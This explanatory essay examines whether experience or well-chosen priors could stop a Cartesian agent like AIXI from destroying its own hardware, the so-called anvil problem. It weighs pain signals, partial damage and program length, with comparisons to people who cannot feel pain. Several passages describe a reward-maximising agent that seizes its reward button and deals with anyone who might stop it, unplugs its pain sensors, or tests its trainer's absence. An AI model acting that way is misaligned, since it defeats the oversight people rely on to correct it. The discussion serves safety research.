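# Whether experience or priors can teach a Cartesian agent to avoid self-destruction

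## Background: an agent that models the world from outside, and the anvil objection

A Cartesian agent, sometimes called a dualistic agent, is an AI agent whose model of the world leaves out its own reasoning. The reasoning is outside the world and interacts with it only by sending actions and receiving percepts. The name refers to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. The anvil problem is an objection to such agents. Their models don't identify any particular hardware as the thing that does their thinking, so an agent may destroy that hardware, for example by dropping an anvil on it. Critics and defenders of AIXI have argued since 2008 over whether this would happen, and whether experience or well-chosen starting beliefs could prevent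 it.

### The player and the game

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, illustrates the Cartesian agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, and he is unharmed if his character dies. His counterpart is Emmy, an embedded agent who is "playing real life". She has no clean input and output channels, she is smaller than the world she reasons about, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of breakable parts as everything around her.

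Alexei's situation has a simple formal version. At each time step *t*, the agent picks an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that maps the history to the next action. An environment is a rule that maps the history and the latest action to probabilities for the next percept. The agent's task is to find the policy that yields the most reward over time.

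In this set-up, the probability of any history is the product of two factors, the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts (Kim and Lee, 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI*). It matters a good deal for the anvil objection that all of the agent's uncertainty about the world is in the second factor, so no hypothesis about the world changes the agent's own probabilities for its actions.

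### AIXI and the universal prior

If the agent knew which environment it was in, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation. AIXI does not know. It spreads its belief over a hypothesis class that contains, roughly, every environment whose probabilities some computer program can approximate from below, and it does as well as it can on average across them. The definition that Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use comes to this, if future rewards shrink at a steady rate:

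$$\pi_{\text{AIXI}} \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The formula's inner sum adds up the rewards $r_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value of that sum when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$. The hypothesis class is $\mathcal{M}$, and $K(\nu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates $\nu$. The weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is therefore larger for environments with shorter programs. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI is the policy that maximises the whole weighted sum.

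These starting weights are the universal prior. As percepts arrive, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to multiply each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave them. A program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight, but draws level once it has predicted with certainty a run of percepts to which the shorter program gave a probability of 1/1,024. AIXI takes its own actions as given, so a hypothesis's weight doesn't depend on how well it would have predicted them.

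Program length also depends on the universal machine, the reference computer used to measure it, so there is a family of universal priors, and designers have some room to choose among them. For pure prediction, the choice does limited harm because changing the machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or malicious choice of machine makes the agent misbehave drastically.

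No program can compute AIXI, and AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own hypothesis class. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world that contains another AIXI therefore falls outside that class. So does a world that contains AIXI itself. AIXItl, a computable variant with limits on program length and running time, has the same problem because it is bigger than any program it can consider.

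### The anvil objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the objection in a blog comment of 15 March 2008. Another commenter had claimed that AIXItl would give us a working AI, given enough processing time. Yudkowsky answered that both AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later drop an anvil on themselves "just to see what happens", because neither can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. *Anvil Problem*, Fox's wiki entry on the objection, records the remark alongside a milder version from a 2012 chapter by Roman Yampolskiy and Fox, which says that AIXI would not care if an anvil were about to fall on it. Yudkowsky's agent has a motive for lifting the anvil, whereas the agent in the 2012 chapter merely fails to step aside.

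AIXI's hypotheses can describe physical objects. One program in the class simulates a room, a robot in the room, a computer in the robot and an anvil on a shelf, all in as much detail as one likes. The problem is in how AIXI plans. To score an action, it averages over the percepts that might follow, takes the best action after each of them, averages again, and so on. It therefore assumes that it will take the best action at every later moment of every course of events it considers, including those in which an anvil has just landed on the computer. Under some hypotheses, all actions after the anvil lands lead to the same blank percept. Under others, there is some probability that no further percept comes, which Martin and colleagues interpret as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Under none of them does the anvil damage the process that picks the best action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025)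 accept this description in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, in the sense that nothing in the environment overwrites its policy, and they also compare it to a person playing a video game.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) states the critics' case most fully, in a mock dialogue. In the discussion beneath it, Bensinger wrote that "AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis." An indexical hypothesis is one about where in the world the agent itself is, so AIXI cannot consider that it is part of the world it models.

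V_V, a commenter there, pointed out a possible loophole. The hypothesis class includes programs that accept one action from the agent, ignore all later ones, and hand control to a subroutine inside the simulated world. If that subroutine behaves much as the agent would, a first action that smashes it leads to poor rewards, and an agent that gave the program enough weight would leave the anvil alone. This seems right, although the subroutine can only approximate AIXI. V_V also raised the harder question of how the agent would come to give such programs much weight in a world where some mistakes are final.

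### Three claims in one

The anvil objection usually arrives as a single thought, but it contains three claims, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

- Representation: a Cartesian agent cannot represent its own destruction.
- Learning: it cannot learn to avoid the actions that would destroy it.
- Behaviour: it will in fact destroy itself.

The claim about representation is the best supported, since it follows from the definition of AIXI and AIXI's own inventor accepts its main point. Stated carefully, the claim is that AIXI can represent a certain computer being crushed, and can represent its percepts ending, but can't represent the crushing as destroying its own ability to choose.

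The claim about learning does not follow from the claim about representation, because an agent can avoid something without knowing what is wrong with it. Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, argues that AIXI will avoid an action if it expects low reward from it, whether or not it understands that the action means death. A commenter imagined an agent whose score drops to zero if a certain computer stops working, and argued that it would act as though it had a ferocious fear of death, regardless of what it understood. Bensinger conceded that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

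The claim about behaviour does not follow from the other two either. An agent that never learns that anvils are dangerous still needs a reason to pick one up. AIXI tries something new only when the weighted sum favours it, so some hypothesis with enough weight would have to predict that the anvil will bring a reward. The reverse inference also fails. A man who knows he is mortal can still die from eating an unfamiliar mushroom, so a self-inflicted death does not by itself show that an agent is Cartesian.

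Formal work has not settled whether AIXI will drop the anvil. Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove the commonly asserted failures of AIXI, concentrating on joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions and its percepts by the same rules. They note that earlier authors had usually assumed without proof that this variant fails. They found that if an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI's predictions can go wrong even in a world where each percept simply copies the action before it. They also found that a standard rescaling of the probabilities lets the variant learn any deterministic environment, even against an adversary. Neither result is about an agent that damages itself, and the arguments on both sides of the anvil question remain informal.

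### Who is arguing

The critics include Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, who presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of his own in a dialogue. Beyond the anvil problem, they argue that AIXI is the wrong ideal to build towards because its prior is biased against the truth about its own situation, which is worse than the ignorance any learner starts with. Bensinger wrote both parts of the dialogue, so Xia's defeats should not count for too much. He also warns that Xia does not necessarily speak for Hutter or other AIXI theorists.

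The defenders are mostly people who work on AIXI. Hutter, of Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice, according to a comment that Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, left under Bensinger's essay. In Wyeth's summary, the agent will watch itself act through its own camera, as a person sees their hand holding a pen, and so build a model of its hardware, "except perhaps the part that produces and stores those ...". This is a large exception because the anvil threatens that part. Wyeth has since become the most active defender. He grants that AIXI as usually defined may destroy itself, but argues that a small change to the definition would mostly fix this. The defenders also include three AIXI specialists who read Bensinger's drafts in 2014 and whose comments he posted without their names. One called the dialogue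 far more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI. Another rejected its main point, arguing that an agent needs to know how its percepts depend on its past actions, which AIXI learns, but does not need to know its own algorithm.

Between them, the defenders and the people who have tried to mend AIXI have produced seven replies to the objection:

- A trainer, or sensors in a robot body, can lower the reward as the agent gets close to a danger, much as pain does for animals.
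- An agent that has lost a camera or a motor and seen its rewards fall can work out what it would cost to lose all of them.
- Engineers can tamper harmlessly with the hardware so that the action carried out differs from the action chosen, and the agent can infer what a heavier blow would do.
- AIXI's hypotheses already leave room for the percepts to stop, so it may hold an estimate of its risk of death which experience can correct.
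- A mentor who knows which mistakes are fatal can keep the agent away from them while it learns.
- Designers can choose the prior, or strike out certain hypotheses, so that the agent expects destruction to be costly before it has had any experience of it.
- Any agent that learns by trial and error can be killed by its first serious error, so dualism may not be what is at fault.

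## Pain signals: punishing the approach to danger

The simplest way to keep a Cartesian agent away from anvils is to lower its reward as it approaches one. AIXI already avoids whatever it expects to lower its reward, so a designer who can make the reward fall before any damage occurs does not need to change AIXI's hypotheses or its definition.

### How the training would work

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia credits a version of this idea to Hutter. A trainer watches the agent and can raise or lower its reward with two buttons. Suppose the agent normally earns 0.5 a step, but gets 0.4 when it picks up an anvil, 0.3 when it lifts the anvil to chest height, and 0.2 when it lifts it to shoulder height. When it puts the anvil down, the reward returns to 0.5. After a few rounds, the hypotheses that tie the reward to the anvil's height have predicted the rewards well, so they have gained weight under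 Bayes' rule. The agent now expects less reward from lifting the anvil than from leaving it on the floor, so it has learned to avoid lifting anvils without any idea that one could crush the computer it runs on.

Sensors can lower the reward in place of a trainer. Wyeth argued that nobody has to explain to AIXI what its body is, in reply to a sceptic who thought this would be hard. Anyone who builds an approximation of AIXI must decide what produces the reward, and if the agent has a robot body, heat and pressure sensors in the robot's skin can reduce it without anyone defining where the body ends. The agent gets the signal long before it knows what the signal means, and later learns which situations cause it.

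Animals have sensors of this kind. Drissi, Woods and Woods (2020), in *Understanding the genetic basis of congenital insensitivity to pain*, explain that nociceptors, the nerve cells that sense pain, respond to potential as well as actual damage. The paper defines potential damage as a stimulus that has not yet harmed many cells but would if it continued. A hot pan, for example, hurts before it has done much damage to the hand. The pain reply depends on this early warning, because an agent could not learn from a signal that arrived only with the fatal blow.

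Defenders also think the agent would not have to be hurt by every kind of hazard. Xia claims that a Solomonoff inductor, a predictor that uses the universal prior, needs to see only eight deadly things that hurt as they get close to predict the ninth. The universal prior favors short programs, and listing volcanoes, cliffs, acid and so on one by one takes a long program. The rule "The reward falls as the robot gets close to something that could break it" is shorter, fits all eight cases and extends to the next.

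This is a fair point, because AIXI is very good at finding short rules. But "the reward falls when the trainer looks worried" also fits all eight cases and may be just as short. The two rules make different predictions about a ninth hazard that the trainer hasn't noticed.

### An illustration: treasure below the cliff

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how effective a brief pain can be. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.99, so each step counts for 1% less than the one before. If the agent is near a cliff and stays put, it earns 0.5 per step forever, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50.

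If it goes over the edge, it first gets one step of zero reward, the worst pain the scale allows. After that there are three possibilities. With probability *p* there is a treasure at the bottom, in the form of a reward of 1 at every later step. With probability *q* the reward is zero at every later step, which adds up to the same total as being dead. Otherwise nothing has changed, and the agent goes back to earning 0.5 a step. The value of going over the edge is then

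$$0 + 0.99\,\big[\,100p + 0q + 50(1-p-q)\,\big] \;=\; 49.5 + 49.5\,(p-q)$$

and this is more than 50 when

$$p - q \;>\; \frac{0.5}{49.5} \;\approx\; 0.0101$$

If the agent sees no chance of permanent zero (*q* = 0), it will jump once it thinks the treasure is slightly more than 1% likely, because the pain takes away only half a unit of reward and the treasure would add 49.5. If it sees a 5% chance of permanent zero, the treasure has to be about 6% likely. If it puts that chance above roughly 49.5%, it will not jump, because the chance of treasure it would need and the chance of permanent zero would add up to more than 1.

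So the pain at the edge moves the threshold by one percentage point, and everything else depends on *q*. More pain of the same kind will not raise *q*. Suppose two hypotheses assign the same probability to everything the agent perceives at the top of the cliff, including pain, and disagree only about what is at the bottom. Bayes' rule then keeps the ratio between their weights at its prior value, however much pain the agent feels at the top.

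A defender of pain signals can reasonably ask why the agent would give the treasure hypothesis much weight. If that hypothesis needs seven more bits than the hypothesis that nothing changes, it starts with 1/128 of the weight, which is already below 1%. Also, a very small edit can often turn a program that puts a permanent 1 at the bottom of the cliff into one that puts a permanent 0 there. *p* and *q* will then be close, and a single step of pain is enough to keep the agent at the top.

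I think this is the defenders' best answer, but it depends on the prior. On some universal machines, the treasure program is the shorter of the two, and an agent whose past risks have mostly led to reward has a reason to favor it.

Designers can also make the pain last longer. If the agent expects *k* steps of zero reward before it finds out what is below, the probability of treasure has to exceed the probability of permanent loss by 0.99<sup>−*k*</sup> − 1. This margin is about 11 percentage points for ten steps. At 69 steps or more, it exceeds 100 points, so even a certain treasure would not be worth the pain.

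### What the agent learns from a punishment

One of Bensinger's objections to this kind of training is that the agent learns what its designers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. If a hazard is strange enough, the trainer will not notice it and will not press the button. AIXI is an excellent predictor, so it will predict this and will not avoid the hazard.

The usual reply is that children are in the same position. Cyan, a commenter with children, wrote that the children would have been maimed or killed long ago by this sort of mistake without their parents' precautions and supervision. Bensinger agreed, and said that an embedded design may be necessary but not sufficient for reasoning well about changes to oneself. For him the question is "whether AIXI ever grows up into a consistently rational agent." The comparison with children helps AIXI's defenders by showing that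 dependence on a teacher's knowledge is not a defect unique to AIXI. But children eventually understand why their parents worried about the road, and can apply the reason to dangers their parents never mentioned.

Punishing the approach to a hazard also makes the agent avoid the whole area. This is fine for a robot that is looking for a cure for cancer and does not need to go near a cliff. But a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal, so the trainer must teach it exactly the right movements.

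A second objection, from the cliff calculation, is that small, passing punishments don't teach an agent to fear a permanent loss. Bensinger argues that if AIXI suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, the sensible Bayesian choice is to jump and find out. Xia answers that a predictor can extrapolate. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of its leading guesses should be 2 followed by zeros forever, and a reward that shrinks steadily towards the edge might likewise lead it to expect zero reward from then on. Bensinger accepts this for the number series but doubts that an agent's experience will be so regular. By the time the agent reaches the cliff, its rewards have risen and fallen irregularly, and every punishment has eventually stopped.

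Xia could have given a better answer than the number series. If the agent has learned that its reward depends on where it is and that it can't climb back up, it can infer that a low reward at the bottom would be permanent. It could learn the first from the trainer's signals and the second from dropping stones, without a fatal fall. This inference would raise *q*, but it depends on knowledge of gravity as well as the pains, and it works only if the agent expects the punishments to continue below the edge.

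Xia proposes making the punishments grow without limit as the agent nears the edge. Bensinger points out that unlimited punishments and rewards lead to Pascal's mugging, a problem in which an extremely unlikely hypothesis controls every decision because the reward or punishment at stake is so large. Xia falls back on a very large but finite punishment, which Bensinger estimates might have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could still collect. In the cliff example, a single penalty of 49, nearly a hundred times the agent's reward for an ordinary step, would offset a treasure it was sure of.

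His complaint about this very large punishment is that no one is going to deliver it. The trainer is trying to trick a superb predictor into a false belief, and a superb predictor may see through the trick. The belief is less false than he makes it sound. An agent that dies at the bottom of the cliff loses 50 units of future reward, so one that expects a penalty of about that size is right about how much is at stake, even if it is wrong about the form the loss will take. The cost is that fear of the penalty could come to dominate everything the agent does. (Designers could also aim for a false fear of an afterlife, which has similar drawbacks.)

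The strongest objection to supervised training is that AIXI can learn that its punishments depend on the trainer. It will notice that the trainer's hands move towards the button just before each punishment. It will suspect that without the hands there would be no punishment, and at some point, when the trainer is away, it will test this by going near the edge and find that no punishment follows. From then on, it will treat the pains as evidence about trainers rather than cliffs. Trainers could hide, or punish at random intervals from another room, but this relies on the agent never finding out how the punishments work. Bensinger expects an agent that does find out to seize the button and deal with anyone who might stop it.

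### Built-in sensors compared with a trainer

Built-in sensors avoid some of the problems of relying on a trainer. They work when nobody is in the room, so the agent can't escape the pain by waiting for the trainer to leave. They also don't need anyone to recognise the hazard at the time. A heat sensor lowers the reward near a lava flow, a burning car or some hot object that no engineer thought of.

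Pain sensors miss some dangers. A heat sensor gives a robot plenty of warning of a fire, but an anvil on a high shelf puts no pressure on the robot's skin until it lands, and the edge of a cliff feels like any other ground. A trainer can foresee both dangers. Engineers could add a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest drop, but they would then be listing hazards in advance, which the sensors were meant to make unnecessary. Human pain has gaps too. According to Drissi and colleagues, nociceptors detect almost every type of tissue damage except that from ionising radiation. A person can therefore stand next to a lethal radioactive source without feeling pain.

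Both methods also rely on the agent's memory of the pain. Bensinger notes that an agent that tampers with its own memory may forget both the tampering and the punishment. Xia would punish the agent as it gets close to tampering, before it can erase anything, but the designers would again need to know what the first steps toward tampering look like.

An agent may also be able to switch its sensors off, as human patients have done. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* recounts the physician Paul Brand's attempts to build artificial pain for people who could no longer feel pain because of leprosy or diabetes. Brand's team made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had immediate benefits. The team then added electric shocks, but patients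 turned the device off before doing something dangerous and turned it back on afterwards.

These patients knew what the device was for and that they could lose a hand to injury. An agent that only maximizes reward has less reason to leave the device alone. If unplugging a sensor raises its reward, unplugging is the best action by its own standard, unless the engineers have put the sensor out of reach or made removing it painful too. Branwen explains that natural pain works because people can't dismiss it. They can push through it for a good enough reason, but it keeps counting against the plan until they change the plan.

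### People who believed in souls

According to Wyeth, Hutter bases his view that AIXI would leave the anvil alone on a comparison with people. For much of history people believed in a soul distinct from the body, and they mostly got along fine. Dualism didn't lead them to destroy themselves, so it need not lead AIXI to do so.

Pain may have protected dualists whatever they believed, or they may not have fully believed in dualism. V_V, commenting on Bensinger's dialogue, observed that religious people wear helmets where heavy things might fall on them, go to hospital when they are ill, and spend much money and effort on staying alive. When another commenter pointed out that most religions with a heaven forbid suicide, V_V answered that a ban on suicide doesn't explain why believers wear helmets. On this view, the ban reconciles an official belief that death leads somewhere better with a working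 belief that death is bad.

If V_V is right, the comparison between AIXI and believers in souls is weaker than it looks. The believers could think about their own deaths and acted on those thoughts. AIXI's dualism is part of how it calculates, and it has no more sensible belief to use instead. Bensinger adds that some believers hold that partial brain damage impairs the mind while total destruction frees it. He takes this as a warning, since these people have death among their hypotheses and still find such an idea natural.

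The historical argument does establish that a creature can hold a false theory of its own mind and survive, given pain, fear and a careful upbringing. To find out how much pain contributes to that survival, we can look at people who don't feel it.

### Life without pain

Some people feel no pain from birth because they have congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of very rare genetic disorders. GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, a reference article for clinicians, reports fewer than 30 known cases in the United Kingdom, or about one person in a million. Their other senses often still work. MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* explains that patients can tell hot from cold but can't sense that a hot drink is burning their tongue. In AIXI's terms, they receive the observation of heat without the drop in reward.

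The injuries begin when the first teeth come in. Infants bite their lips, tongues and fingers, and GeneReviews lists lost fingertips, lost tongue tips and torn-out teeth as common. Older patients break bones without noticing. Almost all of them develop Charcot joints, most often in the ankles, hips and lower spine. These joints break down slowly because no pain makes the patient rest them. Scratches on the cornea can lead to partial blindness.

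*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three girls from one Bedouin family in Israel, aged 15, 5 and 3. All had burn scars and had bitten off the tips of their tongues. They had also broken bones and lost toes with little distress. One girl's broken shoulder was discovered only because it swelled. Their intelligence was normal.

Deaths are harder to count because the disorder is so rare. MedlinePlus states that repeated injuries often shorten patients' lives, but doesn't give a typical age at death. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* (2026), a case report, cites earlier observations that nearly 20% of affected children died before the age of three, though outcomes have since improved a good deal. That figure can't be used to measure the value of pain because it comes from the form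 of the disorder in which patients also can't sweat and can die from overheating. Many of them also have an intellectual disability.

A fairer test is the form caused by mutations in the gene SCN9A, since these patients typically have normal intelligence, sweat normally and lack only pain and the sense of smell. The Bedouin girls have this form, as does a 37-year-old woman whom Wheeler and colleagues (2014) describe in *Case Report*. As a child, she had injuries to her eyes and tongue, burns and fairly minor fractures. Her only other notable medical history was nerve pain that she developed after giving birth.

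For the anvil problem, what patients learn matters more than how often they are hurt. Drissi and colleagues report that in their first ten years, children with the disorder learn to show outward signs of pain, such as saying "ow", but don't learn to avoid what causes it. Males typically fail to learn what is dangerous for their bodies, and some die doing things that pain would have stopped. Branwen's essay relays one such case, a boy in northern Pakistan who walked on burning coals and stabbed himself with knives for street audiences. He died of injuries from jumping off a roof as a stunt.

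Adult women with the disorder, on the other hand, tend to be cautious. Cox and colleagues also describe a British girl who had bitten her fingers from the age of six months, and who by the age of five had stopped because adults had "taught and reasoned with" her. Some people can therefore learn caution without pain, from instruction and from an understanding of what injury means. (An AIXI-like agent might likewise learn from a mentor.)

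These cases weaken Hutter's comparison as a reason for confidence in an AIXI without pain sensors. The boy on the roof could presumably conceive of death as well as anyone else, and that did not save him. The cases also support the pain reply, because they suggest that pain provides much of the protection that critics attribute to understanding one's place in the world. They can't show that pain would be enough for AIXI, since everyone with normal pain also has that understanding, and the cautious women and the British girl show that the understanding matters too.

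Bensinger remarks that people who don't reason about death depend on evolution to have equipped them to avoid it. Animals with badly placed pain sensors left fewer descendants, so a child is born with pain settings that reflect an enormous number of fatal mistakes by others. AIXI has no ancestors, so its engineers would have to supply these settings from what they know.

### Does pain have to be perfect?

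The commenter Peterdjones argued in 2014 that the critics were asking for too much. Pain doesn't protect humans perfectly either, but it trains most of them not to do suicidally stupid things. An unfriendly superintelligence would threaten everyone, so its probability has to be as close to zero as possible, whereas an AIXI that wrecks itself only wastes money. People could reduce their own accident rates further but mostly decide that the extra safety isn't worth it, and a robot's builders could accept a similar trade-off.

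Some medical evidence supports the idea that imperfect pain is useful. Branwen's essay mentions an Italian family, the Marsilis, whose mutation lets them feel pain only briefly. They break bones and get scars, but they avoid the worst harms suffered by people who feel no pain at all.

Bensinger replied that the waste would include time and intellectual effort as well as money, and that pain does nothing to stop people from texting while driving or drinking too much. In those cases the harm comes late or all at once, with no pain beforehand. He also thought that a Cartesian AI would need so much supervision and punishment that it would struggle to outdo humans at adapting to new situations. Peterdjones didn't see why safety training should limit intelligence. It probably wouldn't for familiar hazards, but the limit would appear when the agent has to handle dangers that its trainers don't understand.

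More fundamentally, Peterdjones wanted to know how often the agent would destroy itself, while Bensinger wanted to know why. Bensinger distinguished a newborn that drops an anvil on its head because it has never seen anyone get hurt from a Cartesian agent that does so because its prior is wrong. A robot's owner can reasonably side with Peterdjones, since the damage is the same in both cases, but the cause matters for preventing the next accident. The newborn needs more experience, but a Cartesian agent at the top of a cliff can feel any number of brief pains without changing the probabilities it assigns to what lies below.

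## Damaged sensors and motors as evidence about total destruction

Lasting damage gives an agent better evidence about total destruction than brief pain does. A robot that has lost an arm has experienced having less influence on the world, and one with a cracked lens has experienced seeing less of it. Xia bases a reply on this in Bensinger's dialogue, arguing that it should be fairly easy to show AIXI that its actions are useless when its motor is dead, and that AIXI can then work out that losing its whole body would be bad because it would lose the motor too.

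Suppose a robot sorts parcels with four arms and earns a reward of 0.5 per step. It earns 0.375 after one arm breaks, 0.25 after two and 0.125 after three. The rule "the reward is 0.125 times the number of working arms" is short and has predicted every reward so far, so the agent now gives it more weight. The rule also predicts a reward of zero when no arm works. Cameras could provide similar evidence, with more of the picture going black as each one fails. An anvil that flattens the robot would break all the arms and cameras at once. The agent can therefore expect no reward after the anvil falls, although it has never lost its last arm.

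This avoids a weakness of punishment by a trainer. The robot gets less reward because it sorts fewer parcels, so the loss isn't staged, and it continues when nobody is watching. But the evidence in the example is only about arms and cameras, not the computer. In the discussion under the dialogue, Bensinger pointed out that destroying a robot's arm, or even its whole body, limits what the AI can do without directly damaging its software. So the agent has to learn both that a total loss of input and influence would be permanent and that smashing the computer would cause it.

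### No input and blank input

Critics of AIXI think the difference between dying and sitting in a dark room matters, because a Cartesian agent can predict darkness but not its own absence. One of the three AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's drafts replied that, for AIXI, getting no more observations is not really different from forever getting a fixed observation, such as "black" or "nothing", and a fixed reward. AIXI considers every computable version of this, including versions in which the fixed reward is the worst possible and others in which it is neutral.

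The specialist's claim follows from the way AIXI compares actions. If every later action leads to the same blank percept with a reward of *c*, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the rest of the agent's existence is worth 100*c*, whatever it chooses. If *c* is zero, that value is zero, the same as if the agent's existence had ended. Conversely, a chance that the percepts end is equivalent to a chance of entering a permanent state of zero reward, a result that *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credits to earlier work.

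Bensinger's own character objects that predicting the end of one's experience is like predicting that the next item will be PINEAPPLE when every item so far has been a number, rather than like predicting that the numbers will drop to 0. Xia correctly answers that the zeros are enough. To decide whether to lift the anvil, the agent needs the correct total of future reward, and predicting a permanent run of blanks with zero reward gives it that total.

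If *c* is 0.5, however, the agent expects a reward of 0.5 at every blank step, and it values being crushed at 50, as much as the ordinary life of the agent on the cliff. Partial damage can correct this expectation, but only if the reward depends on what the robot sees and does. The parcel robot's reward falls towards zero as its arms fail. A robot that receives a steady reward by radio, regardless of how well it performs, could go blind and lame without losing any reward, and would learn that blankness is harmless.

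### Every blank so far has ended

It is easier for AIXI to represent a permanent blank than to expect one. Unlike Xia's series 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI's history does not visibly head towards zero. Bensinger points out that every run of 0s in it has eventually been followed by a 1. For example, the lights went off at night and came back on in the morning, and when a motor failed, somebody replaced it. The shortest program that reproduces this history is very unlikely to predict an endless run of 0s after a jump from the cliff.

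Bensinger asks how likely the universe is to cease to exist if you try to make toast again, after a morning of burning and cutting yourself in implausible ways while making it. He thinks a Solomonoff inductor would view death in roughly this way. The comparison is a little unfair to Xia, because a burnt finger is no evidence about the end of the universe, whereas three broken arms are decent evidence about a fourth. The comparison fits better if the robot's earlier injuries were minor and varied, or if each healed.

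Each time engineers repair the robot, the agent has more reason to expect that it will recover from the next breakdown. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the causes of damage and only counts recoveries. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if it has happened *s* times in *n* trials. After eight breakdowns that all ended in recovery, the estimated chance that the next one is permanent is (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%. In the cliff example, an agent with this estimate would still be fairly cautious, jumping only if it gave the treasure a chance of more than about 11%. The estimate falls to 1% after 98 recoveries and to 0.1% after 998. Over a long unbroken run of recoveries, AIXI's estimate would probably fall even faster, because "every breakdown ends" is a very short program.

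Engineers could deal with this by leaving some things broken. If they never fix one of the eight faults, Laplace's rule gives 20% instead of 10%. They also refute the rule that every breakdown ends, so the agent has to look for whatever separates the faults that lasted from those that didn't. A good predictor should find that motors stay broken until someone replaces them. The other seven recoveries then count as seven visits from an engineer, and what the agent expects after the anvil depends on whether it thinks an engineer will come. (It may be right to think so, since people do rebuild robots.)

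Bensinger also doubts Xia's reply because AIXI may learn to value its influence on the world and still expect to keep it by another route after its body is gone. It might expect to lift heavier objects by telepathy without its clumsy body. Or, if cleaning grit off the lens has often improved its view, it might expect to see even better with the whole camera smashed. These predictions sound silly, but they too are extrapolations from partial damage.

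Each time one of the robot's arms broke, nothing on that side of the table moved, which is evidence against the simple version of telepathy. The robot has no such evidence against a version in which telepathy begins only after its whole body is destroyed, because that has never happened. This version needs an extra condition, which adds bits to its program. Whether those bits are enough to make the agent dismiss it depends on how long the competing programs are.

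### Which program is shorter?

The dispute is over two programs that both fit everything the agent has perceived so far. One applies physics everywhere, so the agent permanently loses all input and influence when the anvil smashes the computer. The other exempts the agent's own hardware from physics, so its input and influence continue after the blow. Bensinger believes programs of the second kind are shorter. He argues that for every hypothesis that treats the agent as an ordinary part of physics, some simpler hypothesis matches it about the past but makes unphysical predictions about the future.

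Cyan, a statistician who commented under the dialogue, had the opposite intuition. As the agent learns how the world works, it rules out programs that break the laws of physics in many situations. A program that breaks them only when something smashes this one computer has to single that computer out, which makes the program longer. Cyan suspected that Bensinger's intuition came from comparing a program that has a halt instruction with the same program without it, which is always shorter.

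The commenter itaibn0 replied that every program AIXI takes seriously must already single the computer out. AIXI's hypotheses have to reproduce its inputs and respond to its actions, so a program that simulates a whole universe is useless unless it also specifies which part of that universe the inputs come from. Cyan answered that the agent can correctly learn that its inputs come from a certain computer, but that this is different from believing the computer is exempt from physics, which is false.

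Cyan is right about the distinction, but itaibn0's point is still a problem. Most of the extra bits probably go to locating one computer in a simulated universe, which both programs have to do. Once a program has the address, exempting whatever is there may add very few bits. The difference in length could then be small, and a small difference is enough to decide the matter.

If "physics with no exception" is ten bits shorter than "physics with an exception for me", the prior odds are 1,024 to 1 that the loss is permanent, and an agent that considers only these two programs will leave the anvil alone. If it is ten bits longer, the odds reverse, and the agent gives permanent loss a chance of about 0.1%. In the cliff example, it would then jump for just over a 1.1% chance of treasure. As with the treasure, no amount of experience beforehand will change these odds.

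The choice of universal machine can also add or remove more than ten bits. Leike and Hutter cite the standard theorem that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant. This constant is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other, which is much more than ten bits for most pairs of machines. So Cyan and Bensinger could each be right about a different machine.

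In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano looked more closely at what an exception has to contain. He imagines an agent in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire. In one model of this world, physics determines everything except the signal on the output wire, which is always whatever the agent chose. A second model has no such exception, so physics determines that signal too and the model ignores the agent's choices. Both models predict the inputs perfectly. Christiano assumes that describing the agent's control over the wire takes 10,000 bits, which he considers optimistic. The second model is therefore about 10,000 bits shorter and receives almost all the weight.

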